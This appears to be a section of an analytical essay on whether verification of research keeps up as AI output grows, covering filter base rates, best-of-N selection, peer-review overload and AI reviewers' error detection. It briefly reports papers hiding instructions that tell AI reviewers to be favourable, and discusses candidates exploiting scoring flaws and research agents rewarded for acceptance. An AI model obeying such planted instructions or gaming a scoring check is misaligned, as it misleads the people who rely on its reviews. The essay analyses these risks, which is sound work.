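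## Whether checking keeps pace as AI output grows

The official had one memo to check. Suppose she had instead asked the AI for 1,000 policy ideas and wanted to keep the good ones. Reading them would take much longer, and an idea that passed her check would also deserve less trust, because probably few of the 1,000 would be good.

Take a check that accepts 90% of good results and 5% of bad ones (*s* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.95 in the cost model). If half of 10,000 candidates are good, it accepts 4,500 good ones and 250 bad ones, so about 95% of what it accepts is good. If only one candidate in 100 is good, it accepts 90 good ones and 495 bad ones, and the share falls to about 15%. The check is equally accurate in both cases. Passing it multiplies the odds that a result is good by the same factor of 18:

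$$\text{odds after the check}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{s}{1-d}$$

If half of all results are good, a check that accepts 90% of good results and one in 20 bad ones will leave a pool of accepted results that is about 95% good. If only 1% of results are good, the same check will leave a pool that is only about 15% good. To get back to 95%, the check would have to accept only about one in 2,000 bad results.

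The share of good candidates, *q*, tends to fall when candidates become easier to produce. A researcher with time for three experiments a year picks them carefully, while one whose agents can run 1,000 will include many that are unlikely to work. Better models tend to raise *q*, so it won't necessarily fall, but it may not stay the same either.

### What a second check costs

A second, independent check of the same quality only has to cover the 585 results that passed the first. It raises the share of good results among those that pass from 15% to 77%. A third check covers the about 106 results that remain and raises the share to 98%, leaving 73 good results and about one bad one.

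When few candidates are good, checking them three times takes less human time than doing the work by hand only if a computer does the first check. Even then, if each later check takes four hours, people spend about 38 hours per good result, only slightly less than the 40 hours it takes by hand. If people do all three checks, they spend nearly 590 hours. When half the candidates are good, one computer check and one human check take about five hours of human time per good result and let almost no bad ones through.

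The later checks also have to be independent of the first. A held-out test, or a replication with new data and code, will remove most results that passed by luck. But if one in ten of the bad results that pass the first check has a fault that none of the later checks can detect, about 50 bad results will remain. Only 59% of the final set will then be good, however many more checks of the same kind people run.

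### Keeping only the best

Many projects keep only the highest-scoring candidate instead of every candidate above a pass mark, so a rare scoring flaw is more likely to decide the result as the number of candidates grows. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits such a flaw and beats every candidate that doesn't. The chance that the winner exploits the flaw is 1% with ten candidates, 14% with 150 (roughly the number behind each winning method in Anthropic's August experiment), and over 99% with 5,000.

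Luck in measurement does less harm. If quality and measurement error follow bell curves of the same width, about half of the top-scoring candidate's lead over the average is real. A longer search finds better candidates, but the top score among 1,000 candidates overstates quality by about twice as much as the top score among ten.

A held-out test corrects this with little extra work, because the team runs it only on the winner. But if the winner fails and the team tries the runner-up, then the next candidate, it is also using the held-out test to select. A team that expects to go through 20 candidates needs new tests in reserve, and someone has to inspect those too.

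Zhou and colleagues studied this kind of filtering by drawing 64 answers to each problem and keeping those that an AI checker accepted. In one case, filtering both models' answers with the same checker closed about three quarters of the gap between a 9-billion-parameter model and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family. But the checkers rejected more correct answers on hard problems, where correct answers were already rare. When a strong model had written the answers to the hardest problems, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a checker than a far smaller model. Spending more on the checker may therefore help least on hard problems answered by strong models, where people most need help with checking.

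### Scientific publishing under load

Scientific publishing already has to deal with large numbers of papers that take little effort to produce. arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. Submissions to its AI section grew more than sixfold, according to The Insider (2026). Gault (2026) reports that moderators are struggling to keep up.

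In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who leave unchecked AI text in a paper, such as a chatbot's offer to make changes, according to Maruccia (2026). Since 1 October, it has also limited each author to two submissions a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators have to look at those too. These rules make submitting harder rather than making checking easier, and they haven't yet reduced the total number of submissions. arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

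Conferences have recruited more reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, a major AI conference, received over 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as for 2025. Its committee nearly tripled to more than 28,000 people, so there were fewer submissions per member. But a conference growing this fast has to accept less experienced reviewers, which probably lowers *d*.

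Some reviewers have AI write their reviews. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that the detection company Pangram Labs flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, another leading conference, as entirely AI-generated. This figure depends on the detector's accuracy. Some papers at ICML 2025 contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be favourable.

Reviewers also miss faults that don't take deep expertise to confirm. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 invented citations in papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Software can help more with some checks than others. In *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a tool caught 67 of 68 citations and cross-references that pointed to nothing, with no false alarms. When it ran its full set of checks, which included looking up whether references existed, an AI judge considered 60% of its top findings false.

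Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, describe how reviewer overload can make itself worse. Overworked reviewers make more random decisions, which gives researchers with weak papers more reason to submit them, and this adds to the load. In the cost model, *q* and *d* fall together. A company's own research agents could cause the same problem if their training rewards accepted work and resubmitting carries no penalty.

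A backlog of AI-written research can form quickly even when people volunteer to review it. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a system that produced 166 complete papers without human help during the research. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews in about three weeks, but 26 papers received none. The reviewers found some strong work, along with narrow experiments, weak methods and integrity problems. In an earlier evaluation cited by *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, five of an AI system's 12 experiments failed to run properly, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

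### How many planted errors reviewers find

Human review has never caught errors reliably. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in a manuscript and improved little with training.

AI reviewers now do better than that on several tests. In late 2025, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues) planted errors that undermine a paper's main claims, and *To Err Is Human* tested a checker that looks for objective mistakes in AI papers. The most detailed test, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and ran 12 AI reviewers on them.

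| Test | Planted errors caught by the best single system | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 39% | A model could name ten suspect passages per paper |
| *To Err Is Human* | 60% | People judged about 17% of the alleged mistakes to be wrong |
| Biswas and colleagues | 64% | Survey respondents thought AI reviews contained somewhat more technical errors than human ones |
| Litvak | 71% | Not measured |
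| Nguyen and colleagues | 72% | Users' main complaints were false alarms and trivial points |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 71% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning | For most systems, AI judges called under 10% of flags on unaltered papers clearly false |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because some of these errors are much easier to find than others. They also don't show how well AI would do on natural errors.

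How many errors an AI agent catches depends heavily on its set-up. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the same agent, with the same tools, either one sentence of instructions or a long list of things to check. The list raised its detection rate in astrophysics from 29% to 61%. Even with the list, the agent never opened the cited papers, although it could have, and it caught only 27% of the citation errors. A system that had to open them caught 47%. A team can write such instructions once and use them on thousands of papers.

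The low false-alarm rates are of limited use because they measure the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of sound papers that a reviewer would reject. The system with the best detection rate in astrophysics raised 106 flags on 15 unaltered papers, about seven per paper. Many were probably right, since published papers contain plenty of small mistakes, but a paper with seven flags could still be usable, so someone has to decide which flags matter. Mathematical flags need the most care, because the judges called 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

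### The time it takes to sort the flags

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough estimate of how long this work takes. In the study, 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, some written by people and some by AI. This took them 469 hours, or about seven minutes per judgement, counting a criticism judged by two scientists as two judgements.

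Litvak's best system cost about four cents in model fees for each planted error it caught. But it made 512 comments on ten papers to catch 71 errors. A person spending seven minutes on each comment would need about 60 hours to go through them all, or 50 minutes per planted error. Some of the other comments probably identified real faults that were already in the papers, so the cost per fault is lower than this suggests, but it is still far above four cents, and nearly all of it is for human time.

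The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. The correct AI criticisms tended to be more significant than the human ones, and about a quarter of them raised points that no human reviewer had made. This is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer to a human panel. Replacing the panel would be riskier, because three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the criticisms that a human reviewer made.

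Once an AI names a fault, a person can usually confirm it, but they won't be told about a fault that both the AI author and the AI reviewer miss. Extra AI reviewers may not help much, since a panel of nine AI judges cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* was worth only about two independent votes.

### Relying on the list

People may also look less carefully for anything that isn't on the list. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice instead of one's own checks. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found that people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people without one. They missed events the aid hadn't pointed out, and they sometimes followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

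Suppose a person working alone catches 30% of faults and an AI catches 70%. If they work independently, together they catch 79%. If the person only reviews the AI's list of faults, they catch at most 70%, and every fault of a kind the AI can't detect gets through. The total may drop by only nine points, so the team might not notice.

It isn't clear how strong this effect is in research review. For AAAI's 2026 conference, Biswas and colleagues had AI write an additional review for each of 22,977 papers, in under a day and for less than $1 per paper. Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation, and about half said it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. This suggests that many still formed their own judgments. But the respondents were volunteers, and people may not notice when something influences them.

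A randomised trial would be more convincing. All reviewers would receive papers with planted faults, and some would also receive an AI review that omits one of those faults. If both groups found the omitted fault equally often, teams could hand out AI reviews from the start. If reviewers with the AI review found it less often, they should write down their own objections before reading the review, as the official could before opening her memo.

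### Compute, expert hours and waiting

More output puts different pressure on each kind of work, depending on what its checks consume.

| Kind of work | More compute is enough for | Experts have to | Only time will tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Checking formal proofs | Judge whether the definitions fit | Whether the assumptions hold for future systems |
| Research code | Running tests and known-answer checks | Look for faults nobody listed | Whether other teams can build on the result |
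| Training methods | Scoring methods on benchmarks | Inspect the benchmarks | Whether the gains last in real use |
| Safety evaluations | Comparing tests across many models | Decide what the test should measure | Whether scores predict behaviour after release |
| Interpretability | Scoring labels and interventions | Think of explanations to test | Whether a problem that the tools missed appears later |
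| Governance analysis | Testing links and rerunning sums | Work through the argument | Whether forecasts come true |

Checks in the compute column can grow with output as long as someone pays for them. Expert hours can't grow nearly as fast. A team with 1,000 hours a year for review can spend ten hours on each of 100 results, but only six minutes on each of 10,000. The team can give the most important results more time, but someone has to choose them, and if an AI ranked them, its ranking would need checking too.

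Some checks require waiting. Many results can go through a two-year trial at once, but extra money won't shorten the trial. If a field adopts ten new training methods a year and takes two years to learn whether each one lasts, it relies on about 20 unproven methods at any time. At 1,000 methods a year, it relies on about 2,000, and AI systems trained with those methods may already be producing the next methods.
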